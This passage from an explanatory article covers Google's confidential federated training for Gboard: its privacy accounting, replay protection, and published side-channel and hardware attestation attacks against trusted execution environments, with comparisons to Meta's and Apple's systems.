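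The program can also spread each phone's appearances evenly, because it has all the uploads before it starts. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the old system let a phone join up to eight times, with at least 561 rounds in between. The new one, with 11.8 million uploads, used each phone at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds in between. The old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach a zCDP of 0.232, and the new one needed 5.16.

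Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each arm of the experiment. The new model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model then in use, after adjusting for the same type of noise. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

The threefold improvement is in zCDP. At $\delta = 0.00001$, $\varepsilon$ falls from about 6.1 to 3.4. The old system had come close to the new zCDP value in 2023, when the US English model with secure aggregation reached 0.25, although with a different noise mechanism and fewer rounds. The newer result seems more important for who can verify it than for the size of the improvement.

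So far Google has trained models of up to ten million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between the machines.

### What the operator still sees

Google stores the encrypted uploads and can't read them, but it can see which ones the program uses in each round. The privacy guarantee therefore can't include the gain from random sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest either shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them. Either change would lower the provable privacy loss without adding noise.

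An operator could learn more by restarting a program. Suppose a round releases a sum with noise of standard deviation 10, and the operator stops the program and runs the round again. The second result has fresh noise, so averaging the two reduces the standard deviation to about 7.1. Averaging 100 runs would reduce it to 1. Each repeat adds as much privacy loss, measured in zCDP, as the original round.

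The key service prevents this by recording each release. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that runs 1,000 rounds, saves its encrypted state after each one and releases a model every ten. If it crashes in round 206, a new copy may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because restarting before round 200 would release that round's model a second time. Google can't erase the record without also destroying the decryption keys, because the key service stores them together.

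### Side channels

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, March 2026) describes how an insider at Google could use message lengths to get around differential privacy. The attacks concern counting queries rather than model training.

Suppose a query counts how many people use each app on each type of phone. Several protected machines each count a share of the uploads, then send their partial counts to another machine, which adds them up and applies the noise. The insider fills one machine's share with fake users who all report apps on Android, including Reddit, and adds one real person. The machine's message is 190 bytes long if that person also uses Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if they use Reddit on an iPhone, because its table of counts then needs a new row. The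 insider can therefore tell which type of phone the person uses from the length of the message, without decrypting it.

Memory use leaks information in a similar way. The table of counts grows at fixed sizes, each time it fills up. The insider adds fake entries until one more would make the table grow, then watches whether the real person's upload triggers the growth. The insider can detect this from the host machine with an ordinary performance-monitoring tool.

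Google's fix for the first attack adds random padding to each message, with its length set by noise calibrated to how much one person can change the message. The noise can only lengthen the message, because shortening it would lose data. The relative overhead halves each time the number of groups doubles. For the second attack, Bell-Clark and colleagues propose randomising when the table grows, but they have implemented only the padding. Timing and patterns of memory access remain open problems.

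An honest-but-curious operator could see message lengths too, but it would learn much less from them because it wouldn't insert fake users. Training is probably less exposed to the length attack, since a sum of gradients has one number per parameter regardless of what the phones upload. Memory access may be a bigger problem, because the part of memory the program reads to look up a word's embedding depends on the word. In the 2023 Gboard models, each word's embedding had 96 numbers. At four bytes per number, a standard 4,096-byte page of memory holds about ten words, so an observer who saw which pages the program read might narrow each typed word down to about ten candidates. Bell-Clark and colleagues note that an attacker who controls the host can use existing tools to force a protected AMD machine to reveal which pages it uses.

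### Can the operator break its own hardware?

The new design relies on attestations being genuine. An operator that could forge one could run an altered program, present it as the approved one, and receive the keys, and nothing unusual would appear in the public log.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, showed how to do this on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives its signing key from a 256-bit secret, which AMD stores in fuses that can be burned from 0 to 1 but never changed back. Shen and Qin loaded an outdated version of the chip's firmware, which let them run code that could burn the fuses but not read them. They burned one fuse, restarted the machine, and checked whether the signing key had changed, which happens only if the bit was 0. Repeating this for every bit reveals the whole secret, which lets an attacker sign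 valid reports claiming any firmware version. Google's policies require a minimum firmware version, but that doesn't stop such an attacker, so a policy would have to exclude these chips altogether.

Newer attacks have the same effect or read the protected data directly. *Mior* (2026) changes how an AMD processor routes memory traffic at startup, so some protections never take effect. Using only software, the host can then read and alter protected memory or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that fits onto a server's memory connection and makes the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestations on Intel TDX.

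Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access to be outside the scope of their products' protections, SecurityWeek reported about an earlier attack of this kind. That may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server and fears other customers or a hacked host, but it is a serious gap when the suspected party owns the data center and so has physical access to the servers.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known limitations, but all of the attacks that exploit them require tampering with the machines. An operator that only reads what it receives would gain nothing from them.

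### Meta, Apple and the critics

Meta's training system, Papaya, is closer to the old arrangement. Daly and colleagues describe how phones compute the updates and trusted hardware on the server adds them up. If that hardware's security failed, Meta would see individual updates rather than text. Apple has also built a federated system for its keyboard and Siri's speech recognition.

Apple and Meta also use protected servers to run AI models too large for a phone on their users' data. Apple's system is Private Cloud Compute, and Meta's is Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its fingerprint of the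 software, so an insider could have added malicious code while the attestation still looked correct. Meta fixed 16 problems fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors concluded that such systems can protect privacy if developers get hundreds of details right, and they expect other systems to repeat the same mistakes.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported another weakness that affects Meta's system. A phone can check a genuine protected machine and still send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none stopped the attack. Gboard phones check a signed key instead of opening such a connection, so this attack may not work against them.

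Privacy advocates have objected to the whole approach, mainly for messaging. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg argues that the foundations of confidential cloud computing are shaky, especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and that the computation should stay on the user's device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are also less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone.

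Their argument has some force for Gboard, since its old design kept the text on the phone. But that design also let the server see individual updates for most of its models, and a malicious server could have sent doctored models to extract more. The new design clearly protects better against an operator that follows the rules. It also protects better over time, because Google could have stored old updates and attacked them years later, while encrypted uploads become useless once the key service erases the keys.

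The new design is riskier than the old one if the operator is willing to attack its own machines. A successful attack would expose the text people typed without any need for gradient inversion, and no clipping or noise would limit what the operator learned. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes the system's original design, allows for adding cryptography that splits trust among several parties, as a second defence if the hardware fails or leaks.
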